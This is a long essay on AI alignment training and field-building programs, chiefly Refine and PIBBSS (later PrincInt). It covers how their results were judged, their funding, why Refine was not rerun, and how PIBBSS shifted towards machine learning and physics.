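Experts disagree about alignment research even when judging fairly conventional work. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience score AI-written proposals for safety experiments on a scale of 1 to 5. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals answering the same question, another agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

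After the researchers discussed the proposals, agreement rose to 68% on the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident, but stayed close to chance on less confident judgements. Agreement on the final benchmark is higher, at 77%, partly because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher saw a large difference in quality.

Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone had misread a proposal, found it confusing or not known about earlier work, all of which discussion can fix. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would keep working in new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Discussion is less likely to settle these last two kinds of disagreement. They would probably matter more for Refine's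 ideas, many of which nobody could yet test by experiment.

A simple model gives some idea of how reliable outside judges might have been. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each judge picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two judges agree 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of five such judges would be right about 72% of the time. If they agree 68% of the time, those figures rise to 80% and 94%. Refine had five judges, but not all of them had promised to look at everyone's work, so some of it may have been judged by fewer than five. The calculation also assumes that judges make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful in such a small field.

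Researchers have similar trouble outside alignment. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people chose which of two research proposals would make the better next experiment. Their agreement was 0.238, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Only 39 of 60 pairs produced a clear majority. But they recognised a deliberately naive proposal in 11 of 12 judgements, so a panel could probably have identified any plainly bad work for Shimi, even if it could not reliably have picked the most promising idea.

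Grantmakers face the same difficulty. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, approved $100,000 for Kosoy's research although he had not found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied mainly on references and her contributions to other discussions. Her work had been public for years, so a newcomer's agenda would be even harder to judge after three months.

Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Alex Turner's research but thought the grants to him were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner kept finding more interesting things than Habryka had expected. This suggests that a good question for judges of an unfamiliar agenda is whether the work has changed their minds about anything.

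### What the funders wrote

The Long-Term Future Fund published only one real assessment of either program, before the first fellow arrived. In the fund's report for the second half of 2021, Bergal and colleagues included Hubinger's reasons for funding PIBBSS. One was to learn whether people from other fields would stay in the alignment field.

The fund's next report, which Hubinger did not help write, doesn't answer that question. It has one line on another $180,200 for PIBBSS in June 2022, to pay for extra fellows and the residency, and one on $100,000 in March 2023 for six additional fellows the following summer. The fund's two grants for 2022 come to $485,200, or about $24,000 per fellow. The managers sometimes reviewed a grant in writing after the money was spent. In 2023, for example, Linchuan Zhang wrote that he had become more confused about the value of a $200,000 grant to the forecasting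 site Manifold Markets. The managers published no such review of PIBBSS.

The 2023 grant, which paid for more fellows, is still a mild sign of approval. The fund had become stricter at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and its managers estimated that they would have turned down 28% of their earlier 2022 grants under the new standard.

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with similar priorities, also recommended $239,000 for a PIBBSS summer fellowship. Its public description gives the grant's purpose but no opinion of the 2022 cohort. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so the two funders' decisions are not entirely independent endorsements.

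The fund's list has no entry called Refine. The closest is a $234,121 grant to Jessica Cooper in March 2022 to try out a new London organisation meant to greatly increase the number of AI safety researchers. Shimi had planned an independent laboratory with Cooper before Refine, so this grant may have paid for Refine, but the entry doesn't confirm this.

The fund also supported some participants individually after the programs ended. Bricman received $50,182 in November 2022 for a project on getting language models to debate each other, and Tamsin Leake received $30,000 in February 2023 for work on formal alignment. Among the PIBBSS fellows, Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 to free him from teaching during his PhD. These grants show that someone outside the programs thought these people were worth supporting, but they are not a fair way to compare the two programs, because many PIBBSS fellows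 already had university posts and needed the money less.

### When to judge

Both sets of organisers judged their programs early. When PIBBSS advertised the next fellowship in *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, it said that most of the 2022 fellows were still working towards publishable results. The organisers would not give details without the fellows' permission, but hoped to eventually list the fellows' publications on a web page. Until then, an outsider had almost no way to check the estimate that 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress.

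Shimi's own score might be different today, because some judges would count Leake's later work on formal goals as a radically different agenda.

Waiting longer makes it easier to see which ideas were useful but harder to say what a program contributed, because people change jobs and meet new colleagues. A follow-up after a year or two would have been a reasonable compromise. Asking all 25 participants what they were working on and what had led them to it might have taken an organiser a few days. For PIBBSS, it would also have answered the question Hubinger raised when he recommended the grant.

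## Why Refine was not run again

Adam Shimi announced the end of Refine in *What I Learned Running Refine*, before he gave the results. Conjecture had no plans for another cohort, and by November 2025 the Alignment Forum's page on the program described it in the past tense. Shimi gave three practical reasons for stopping. He had also come to doubt that Refine was aiming at the right thing, and this doubt explains the decision better.

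### The practical reasons

Shimi wrote that a version of Refine that fully aimed at its goal would take more effort. None of the five participants had developed a radically different agenda, and he thought he had not pushed hard enough for one when he advertised the program, chose the participants and taught them.

A second cohort could have fixed some of these problems with little work. Shimi already knew which exercises he wanted to add, and preparing them might have taken a few weeks. Recruiting linguists and sociologists would have been harder, because most of them would have had to learn about alignment first. One person who had talked to Shimi about Refine thought that three months was clearly too short, but that a much longer program would demand more of whoever ran it. Fixing everything would have required a larger program with more staff.

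Refine depended almost entirely on Shimi. Conjecture handled the logistics, but he made the case for the program, chose the participants, taught them, mentored all five and judged the results. He also led Conjecture's epistemology team. The team could have supplied more generalist mentors, but its only other members were Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. Most improvements to Refine would therefore have taken time from his research. If he had run the first cohort with a deputy, Conjecture might have been able to continue the program without him.

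His next reason was that SERI MATS was doing a great job of increasing conceptual research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. This is odd because in July he had partly blamed the shortage of new approaches on the kind of mentorship SERI MATS offered. The success of SERI MATS was a good reason to stop only if he now cared less about radically new agendas.

He also thought his team's work was far more fundamental and neglected than field-building. The day before Shimi's post, Conjecture (2022) published a review of its first eight months. It still held that the field needed many different approaches, but it had limited money and had decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda. It called funding for alignment heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", which presumably meant the collapse that month of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who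 had invested in Conjecture.

Shimi did not mention money, and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for the first cohort. But Refine was supposed to find directions that nobody at Conjecture had thought of, which was an awkward fit for a company that had just chosen a single direction.

### Leaving the hard question to others

Shimi's deeper change of mind was about the goal itself. His argument went roughly like this:

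1. The hardest part of alignment is working out what, concretely, people need to do to solve it, and who would be best at doing it.
2. A program that creates new researchers doesn't answer this. It leaves the question to "the next generation".
3. That can be the right choice if there is plenty of time, because the benefits of training people build up over the years. It can also be right for someone who has no ideas of their own.
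4. Shimi thought time was short, and he had a plan for tackling the question himself.
5. He should therefore work on it directly, especially since he thought he was worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew.

He had become confident in his own team's plan, but his view of how much time was left does not seem to have changed. In the July piece for Conjecture, he had already used short timelines to argue for more approaches, and in September he was planning for a time frame of 5 to 15 years.

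Time also matters less to the argument than Shimi suggested. Suppose that running another program costs him one year of research and adds N researchers who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Each takes d years to become useful, and then does a fraction q of what he could do in a year. If T years are left after the program, he gains

N × q × (T − d)

years of work like his own, in exchange for the one year he gave up. The table assumes that newcomers need two years and are then half as useful as he is.

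| Years left | Gain if the program adds one researcher | Gain if it has a one in five chance of adding one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 15 | 6.5 years | 1.3 years |

If the program reliably adds one researcher, it is worth a year of Shimi's time even at the short end of his estimate. If it has only a one in five chance of adding one, it takes more than 12 years to make up for that year. The result depends heavily on whether participants would have joined the field anyway. Four of Refine's five participants had already thought about alignment at length, which supports Shimi's decision not to run it again.

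The calculation also assumes that the newcomers work on the question that matters. Shimi worried that they might not. A hundred researchers add little if they all leave the hard part to somebody else, however much time they have.

But if hard questions need many people with different views, as he argued in July, he should have been wary of relying on his own team's plan. He could reply that hardly anyone else was studying the epistemology of alignment, so his own work on it added to the variety he had wanted Refine to create.

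He had also promised in July that if Refine failed, Conjecture would learn as much as it could and "iterate on other options" for producing varied conceptual research, but this did not commit the company to a second cohort. Shimi published a frank account of what went wrong and passed some lessons to SERI MATS. Conjecture mostly dropped the plan to try other options when it settled on a single agenda. It still helped other people's programs as fiscal sponsor for a SERI MATS cohort in London and for ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment research. A fiscal sponsor handles money and legal matters for a project that is not a legal organisation.

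### What Shimi's team did instead

*Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022) had described the team's plan in September, while Refine was still running. The three researchers had asked Refine's participants, colleagues at Conjecture and five established researchers, including John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, what took up most of their time. Four activities came up often, and for each one the team found historical cases in which people had managed without it.

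| Costly activity | A case where people did without it |
|---|---|
| Running experiments | Einstein developed relativity from known laws of physics, without new experiments |
| Turning intuitions into mathematics | Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism through careful experiments and drawings of lines of force |
| Combining scattered insights into one theory | The International Temperature Scale joins 14 separate scales and ranges |
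| Proving theorems | Computer scientists gathered evidence for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their answers are easy to check, without a proof |

The team thought that researchers often follow methodological habits they have stopped noticing, such as assuming that only a proof can establish whether a statement is true. It planned to help them notice these habits and to suggest alternatives from the history of science. Shimi expected that answering even one or two of the team's questions would help, so the work could be useful within 5 to 15 years.

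The cases are a little misleading as advice, since many more people must have tried to do physics without new experiments and failed. Shimi knew this, and included a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody should think Einstein's way of working is easy.

The plan also weakens his case against Refine. If the team succeeded, Wentworth, Kosoy and others would do better research, but Shimi would again be leaving other people to solve alignment. The plan's main advantage over Refine was that these researchers were already trained, so the benefits would come sooner.

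In July he had expected the two projects to support each other, with his team supplying mentors for programs like Refine. Under the September plan, Refine's participants would be among the first people to test the new methods. By November he saw the projects as competing for his time. Ending Refine meant losing a group of newcomers who could test the team's ideas.

Conjecture credited the team with clarifying the company's strategy and taking on philosophical questions that few others were working on, but judged that the team's work so far had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". Neither Refine nor the epistemology research had met the company's standard, so Shimi was choosing between them based on their promise, and he was naturally more hopeful about his own research.

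The company's plans soon changed again. In February 2023, according to Conjecture's *Latest Articles* page, it announced cognitive emulation as its new main research direction. The aim was to build AI systems that reason like humans and have limits people can predict, as a step towards full alignment. Epistemology was supposed to be part of the unified agenda Conjecture had been drafting in November, and the epistemology team, which studied how people reason, may well have contributed to cognitive emulation. But epistemology seems to have lasted less than a year as a separate research program.

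### What critics said

One reader of Shimi's post asked whether SERI MATS would cover most of what Refine had offered, or whether somebody should start a "Refine 2.0". Shimi replied that the main thing he did not expect SERI MATS to provide was outreach to very different kinds of people. He thought there was a reasonable chance that PIBBSS would provide this, so he was not sure there was a gap to fill.

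In June 2023, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They called most of its research low quality and recommended most other AI safety organisations over it as places to work. Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece". The critics wrote only a few lines about Refine, saying that it had apparently not achieved its goals and that Shimi had moved on to other projects. They based this on Shimi's own account, so it is not independent evidence that the program failed.

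The discussion that followed is more relevant to Refine. One reader argued that an organisation seeking rare, large successes should expect to produce little at first, and that criticising it for this pushes researchers towards safe, minor projects. The critics asked how anyone could judge an organisation except by its output. They thought $10 million and about twenty staff were a lot to commit to speculative work.

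Refine was much cheaper than that. Three months of stipends for five people came to about $45,000 after tax, plus travel and housing. A funder looking for rare successes could have paid for several more cohorts if someone had been willing to run them.

### Whether SERI MATS took up Refine's ideas

Shimi had given the SERI MATS organisers some material on epistemology, including a short reading list on the history of science. He wanted participants to learn how messy scientific progress usually is and why productive mistakes matter. He understood that the organisers would include the material in a later program.

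Little of it was visible to outsiders the following spring. Roman Leventov, who had argued against Shimi's call for many new approaches, looked through the previous cohort's seminars and then wrote *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. He found almost nothing on the philosophy of science or research strategy, apart from a session on technical writing and a debate about how much to invest in interpretability. He noted that university students usually learn good research habits by spending years around their supervisors. SERI MATS participants had only months, so he thought the program should teach these habits directly.

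One of the directors replied that the program did more than the list of seminars suggested. The previous cohort had workshops on choosing a research strategy and breaking down problems, as well as regular one-to-one meetings with support staff other than their mentors. The organisers were also planning workshops on originality for the summer. Leventov replied that they already seemed to be doing most of what he had asked for.

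Like Refine's generalist mentor, the support staff could question a participant's plans without having an agenda of their own to promote. But the director did not mention Refine as the source of any of this, and said the program did not endorse "maximizing originality". Shimi's ideas probably had some influence, but SERI MATS remained an apprenticeship program.

It also grew much larger. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that applications to MATS, as the program is now called, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Shimi was right that it would produce researchers on a scale Refine could not.

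Its growth did little for new agendas. MATS staff interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) and found that the companies building the largest models mainly wanted people who were good at running experiments. Funders told them they would rather support proposals on a few promising existing directions than many speculative new ones. A new Refine cohort would have had trouble finding money or jobs afterwards.

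In the discussion, a MATS representative wrote that the program wanted to support new ideas where it could, but that it was not Refine. The representative added that few mentors, jobs or grants were available to newcomers doing theoretical work. One critic replied that not being Refine was no reason to avoid doing some of what Refine did, and that a training program should not simply follow demand. The critic argued that if the field had 10,000 people working on interpretability and ten on agent foundations, nearly all the jobs would be in interpretability, whether or not it was the better approach.

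### Later attempts at the same aim

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, tried another way of finding new approaches to alignment. It had been using its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, and in late 2023 it announced that it would also work on alignment. Its reasoning was close to Shimi's. It thought researchers had explored only a small part of the possible approaches and might be stuck on ones that looked good only compared with similar approaches.

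The company listed ten neglected ideas and offered prizes for others. One was to work out how human brains produce empathy and self-control and build something similar into AI systems. Another was to find promising people in overlooked fields such as neuroscience and help them contribute, which is close to what PIBBSS does.

AE Studio had its own employees and income, so it could test an unusual idea itself without asking an independent researcher to live on short-term grants. But its staff were mostly engineers and data scientists, who naturally favoured ideas that suited their skills.

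The 2026 AFFINE seminar came closer to Refine. It brought thirty people together for a month to think about the foundations of alignment, and the organisers told them not to worry about producing results. At first the participants did not believe this and tried to guess what the organisers really wanted. It helped when the organisers said plainly that the aim was ambitious theory and that nobody expected much progress on it in a month. Refine had done nearly the opposite, setting regular days for publishing posts.

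AFFINE relied on many people. Its organisers thanked 19 mentors, including Kosoy and Linda Linsefors from Refine, as well as nine people who ran the event and four who looked after participants' wellbeing. Participants also taught each other, using an app that showed who could explain which topic. This got around the shortage of mentors, and nobody's view of the problem could dominate as easily as Shimi's could at Refine.

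The AFFINE organisers also had a new version of the worry about leaving the hard question to others. They expected AI companies to hand alignment research to AI systems by default. Leventov had already written in 2023 that OpenAI and Conjecture both planned to do something like this. The organisers thought current models were much better at solving well-defined problems than at defining them, and that people would struggle to check research they could not do themselves. They therefore wanted to train people to ask the right questions, whereas Shimi had given a similar worry as a reason to stop training people.

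It is too early to know whether AFFINE worked. Asked whether they would recommend it, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10, but Refine's participants had all recommended their program too. The organisers said that the next seminar should begin with the hardest problems and the gaps in existing models, much as Shimi had concluded after Refine. They hoped to hold it as early as the end of 2026, and also planned a fellowship for people who need longer than a month.

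## How PIBBSS changed after its first cohort

The PIBBSS organisers decided in late 2022 that their fellowship was worth running again, with three main changes. According to *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022*, they wanted to get fellows to publish more and sooner, teach machine learning better, and be more careful about applicants whose academic careers pulled them towards other work.

### What became of the three repairs

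The organisers' biggest changes concerned publishing. In 2023 each fellow wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end of the summer. Each report covered the research goal, the plan, how the work was supposed to make AI safer, and a "pre-mortem", in which fellows imagined that their project had failed and explained why. Fellows then presented their work at a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. Nora and Dusan were much more excited about the research than they had been the year before. According to their list of projects, only one fellow submitted no written work.

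However, in a September 2024 discussion, after she had left the leadership, Ammann wrote that she had not been entirely happy with the concrete output of the first two years.

Evidence of better machine-learning teaching is harder to find. Nora and Dusan named three changes to the program (the reports, the symposium and a period when everyone worked in one place), none of which was a machine-learning course. A year later the organisers still thought that fellows doing experiments needed more technical support. They eventually settled on pairing senior theorists with experienced research engineers. This is sensible for a professor of mathematics, who would learn little about software in one summer, but it costs more than lectures.

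The organisers partly stopped resisting academic career incentives. In 2022 they had regretted that fellows held back results for journals, but by 2024 they were listing conference papers among their successes. One of these, on artificial learners that motivate themselves, had begun in the 2022 fellowship. It very likely came from the project on reward-shaping in brains that the organisers had praised without naming its author. The paper took two years to appear, long after they had judged the first cohort.

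### The second and third cohorts

The last row of the table is a rough count based on the organisers' descriptions of the projects.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Where they worked | Anywhere, with an optional office in Prague | Remotely, then six weeks together in Prague | Together in London for three months |
| Retreats | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fellows directly studying neural networks or language models | 7 | 6 | 8 |

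The typical 2023 fellow was finishing a PhD or was already a postdoc. A few worked without a mentor, an option the organisers reserved for people with an exciting idea and evidence that they could work alone. The organisers thought this went well, and it eased the shortage of mentors that had also limited Refine.

Much of the 2023 work was still far from present-day machine learning. Martín Soto studied agents that stick to whatever plan looked best in advance. Suppose someone offers to toss a coin and pay $10,000 on heads, but only to people who would hand over $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average, but after tails, paying only loses $100. Soto took the harder case, in which the "coin" is a mathematical fact the agent hasn't worked out yet, and found an algorithm that has many of the properties decision theorists want but lacks some important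 ones. Ninell Oldenburg built a simulated community whose members infer its rules by watching who follows and who breaks them, to test whether agents with different starting beliefs would settle on the same rules.

In 2024 the fellowship moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by many AI safety groups. PIBBSS reported that the fellows were more senior again, that their results were closer to publication, and that more fellows engaged with current AI systems.

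Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into thousands of features, ideally one for each concept. If features were independent, two that each appear in 1% of words would appear together in 0.01%. Clarke found that features appear together much more often than independence would predict, so someone who interprets them one at a time may miss what a group of them represents.

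Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Timaeus uses. The theory scores how well a type of model explains n data points. Lower scores are better, and for large n the score is roughly

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

where L is the loss at the best setting of the weights, λ measures how complex the model effectively is, and m is a whole number that separates models with the same λ. Textbook treatments usually leave the constant unspecified, and Liokumovich derived it. Even with a million data points log n is only about 14, so the constant can decide which of two similar models comes out ahead.

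The mentors seem to have been satisfied. Six of the eight who rated their fellow's results gave at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. One called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability, which the organisers quoted as a highlight. The compliment places the work within an existing field, but PIBBSS had set out to add something that field lacked. Two thirds of the 2024 fellows studied neural networks or language models, up from a third. This shift is probably why the organisers, who regarded variety as the program's usual strength, wanted a better balance in later cohorts.

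### Paying people to stay longer

The fellowship's three months were a short time to learn a new field and produce something in it. In autumn 2023 PIBBSS advertised for research affiliates, who would receive $5,000 a month for at least six months to pursue their own agendas. Affiliates had to submit a report each quarter and attend retreats, and they got regular calls with an adviser, help with travel and computing, and introductions to other researchers. The organisers hoped that some affiliates would open up neglected lines of research or start new groups.

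This is close to what Adam Shimi wanted from Refine, but PIBBSS chose people who were further along. Affiliates needed a strong understanding of alignment, evidence of good research judgement and a promising direction before they arrived, which is roughly the stage Shimi had hoped his participants would reach by the end.

Its best-known result came from Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had spent over a decade studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour. Shai and his colleagues trained a small network of the kind behind language models on sequences from a simple process with hidden states. Predicting such a sequence as well as possible requires tracking how likely each hidden state is. When plotted, those probabilities form an intricate pattern, which researchers can calculate beforehand using computational mechanics, a theory from the physics of complex systems. Shai's team found the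 same pattern in the network's internal activity. Shai later founded a research organisation, Simplex, to develop the approach.

PIBBSS's engineers considerably improved Shai's experiments, but Ammann noted that the ideas were already fairly mature. Shai's success is therefore better evidence that PIBBSS could speed up a good agenda than that it could start one.

### New leaders, two of them from Refine

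Ammann stepped down as director in mid-2024. She explained in *New Executive Team and Board* that she was joining a program on provably safe AI at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dušan Nešić, who had run operations since autumn 2022, and Lucas Teixeira, who had managed the affiliates, took over together.

Teixeira had been on Shimi's epistemology team at Conjecture and had helped run Refine. Ammann joined the new board alongside Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Refine's five participants, who advised PIBBSS on which academics to approach. So although Conjecture never ran a second Refine cohort, people from Refine now had a large influence on PIBBSS.

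Teixeira shared Shimi's interest in the history of science and recommended an earlier book by Hasok Chang, *Inventing Temperature*, but drew a more practical lesson from it. Teixeira wanted theorists to test their ideas on existing AI systems early and often, rather than go through a long period of philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering.

### How much machine learning is too much

The new direction worried one of PIBBSS's supporters. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave it $25,000 in September 2024 through Manifund, a website where donors publicly choose projects to fund. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that it mainly supported basic research, some of which was unlikely to prove useful. He thought this research might still matter a great deal if alignment turned out to be much harder than he expected, for example if early AI systems could not be trusted to help with alignment research.

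Kidd also argued that the field needed people who connect theory with experiments and sometimes start entirely new approaches. He thought such people usually take one to two years to develop. MATS lasted ten weeks and chose people to fit its mentors, so he considered it far from ideal for them.

His main reservation was that PIBBSS seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability. He called this a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas" and he knew of no better one.

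Ammann replied that theory without experiments tends to drift. She had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because the theorists never had to make a testable prediction. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas at their earliest stage and develop them until they had enough evidence to attract support elsewhere. She favoured giving 10 to 15% of fellowship places to people doing experimental machine learning, and said she would start to worry above 20%.

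A recent mentor who worked on interpretability suggested 10 to 20%, with half of that for interpretability. He argued for including it because PIBBSS would take people whom MATS would reject. A program that picks the top tenth of applicants by skill will rarely select the tenth with the most varied backgrounds, and interpretability also needed new perspectives.

These percentages amount to only a few people in a small cohort. With 12 fellows, two are about 17% of the total and three are 25%. Whether the 2024 cohort broke Ammann's rule depends on which projects count. Clarke's was clearly experimental interpretability, but a few others involved experiments on language models by people who were not machine-learning researchers, and Ammann may have meant only projects like Clarke's.

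Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked Teixeira whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, who did not seem to depend on quick experiments with the technology of their day. Teixeira said it would, and doubted that Carnot or Shannon had managed without the industry around them. That is fair for Carnot, who was writing about steam engines. Darwin is a better example for Scholl, since he spent two decades collecting evidence before he published his theory. Teixeira conceded that the program should not be limited to one director's taste, and pointed out that mentors made the final choice of fellows.

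One reader also objected to Kidd's own reasoning, expecting AI companies to rely on methods that work only if progress is gradual. If progress was gradual, the reader argued, nobody would need the deeper theory, and if it was sudden, the companies wouldn't have switched to it in time. Kidd answered that theory would help most if governments paused development and set AI systems to work on alignment, because people would need some theory of their own to check the results. The reader found this the most persuasive case for such work, but was still unsure how much people would be able to understand.

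### The money

PIBBSS had little money in reserve in its first years. Open Philanthropy granted it $239,000 in March 2023, and Manifund's Austin Chen identified another $186,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year. In 2024 four funders shared the cost of the fellowship, but the organisers still had to cancel the closing retreat. They regretted this because fellows had valued a proper ending more than the organisers had expected. Gavin Leech, a researcher who had helped with admissions, wrote that PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding, although its research might take many years to produce results.

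PIBBSS asked donors on Manifund for $3 million, enough for 18 months of operations, seven technical staff and a fellowship of 20. The smallest version of the plan cost $1.2 million and covered one year with ten fellows. Each extra fellow cost about $30,000, including a $9,000 stipend.

Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three Open Philanthropy grants in April 2025, totalling $1,686,290, about seven times the 2023 amount. Their stated purpose, almost unchanged, was to fund a summer fellowship for academics who study parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. As in 2023, Open Philanthropy published no assessment of earlier cohorts. The increase is still a strong sign of approval, and it came when, according to Kidd, the large safety funders were moving towards applied work.

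### Mathematicians, physicists and a new name

Several of the newer programs are for mathematicians and physicists. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertised six weeks in London, or remotely, with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. In the residency's announcement, the organisers said they hoped residents would go on to win funding and start research groups. Iliad treated the residency as a pilot. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, two London programs grew out of it, a month-long taught course and a three-month mentored fellowship.

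The organisation also joined with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, to offer two-year postdoctoral positions on the mathematics of interpretability, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. These positions deal with the old problem of conflicting incentives better than anything PIBBSS tried in 2023, because a mathematician can spend two years working on neural networks without leaving academic mathematics.

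The organisation was still using the name PIBBSS in January 2025, but by the time it advertised these posts, with January 2026 deadlines, it was calling itself PrincInt, short for Principles of Intelligence. The fellowship is still called the PIBBSS Fellowship.

In July 2026 PrincInt launched a research division that applies statistical physics to interpretability, announced in *Introducing PIRAMID*. Several of the division's leaders had been affiliates. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because they cannot track every molecule, and the division is looking for similar large-scale quantities to describe neural networks, which also contain a good deal of randomness. One team works on the theory, another builds tools for examining and steering real models, and a third creates artificial data with a known structure so that researchers can check whether a tool has found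 real structure or only something plausible.

The check on artificial data is the most convincing part, since interpretability researchers often have no known correct answer to check their results against. The division hoped to turn the data into a public test within a year. PrincInt also admitted that fully reverse-engineering an AI system is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping it under control. PrincInt's funders include the UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

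Teixeira had defended the change of emphasis as an update to the founding idea. Brains and markets were always stand-ins for future AI that nobody could study directly. Today's neural networks are stand-ins too, and probably closer ones, though researchers need to remember that future systems may differ. This reasoning follows naturally from Ammann's original argument about epistemic access, and statistical mechanics was one of the fields she and TJ had invited in 2022.

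But the physics work no longer relies on the original bet on shared principles, under which someone who understands ant colonies or institutions knows something about AI. A physicist who applies the mathematics of gases to a neural network borrows a method without assuming that gases and neural networks share principles of intelligence. It also avoids most of the vocabulary problem that slowed the first cohort's biologists, because the mathematics of large random systems needs much less translation to apply to networks.

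### Room for the social sciences

PIBBSS has brought the social sciences back mainly through the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has its own interest in them. For 2025 the foundation funded up to six places that PIBBSS reserved for projects on cooperation among AI systems. The organisers wanted behavioural economists, political scientists who study coalitions, organisational psychologists and anthropologists, and offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant. Reserving places and paying for referrals do more to attract people from a field than mentioning it in a general call for applications.

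Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes one project from the foundation's earlier support. Aron Vallinder, a 2024 fellow, studied whether groups of language models develop lasting habits of cooperation. One of the tests was the public goods game. Suppose four players can each put money into a pot, which the organiser doubles and splits equally. Every dollar a player puts in returns 50 cents to that player, so each does best by giving nothing, but if everyone gives $10, everyone gets back $20. Economists and anthropologists have watched people play this game for decades, and language models can play it with hardly any changes.

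PrincInt also helped the foundation, AI Safety South Africa and the University of Cape Town run a fellowship for junior researchers in Cape Town, Africa's first on cooperative AI. The 2026 summer cohort of PrincInt's own fellowship worked in London and received $4,000 a month plus help with housing. The first winter cohort was due to spend November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town. PIBBSS planned for about 20 fellows there, with $3,000 a month, accommodation, office meals and a return flight. It counted more than 73 alumni in government, AI laboratories, universities and independent research.

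The winter call also invited social scientists and people from the humanities. The organisers would help applicants develop a project, so a political theorist no longer had to find a mentor's proposal that fit. But each applicant still had to match with a mentor, and the mentor pool has shifted towards mathematics and interpretability, so it may have little to offer a political theorist.
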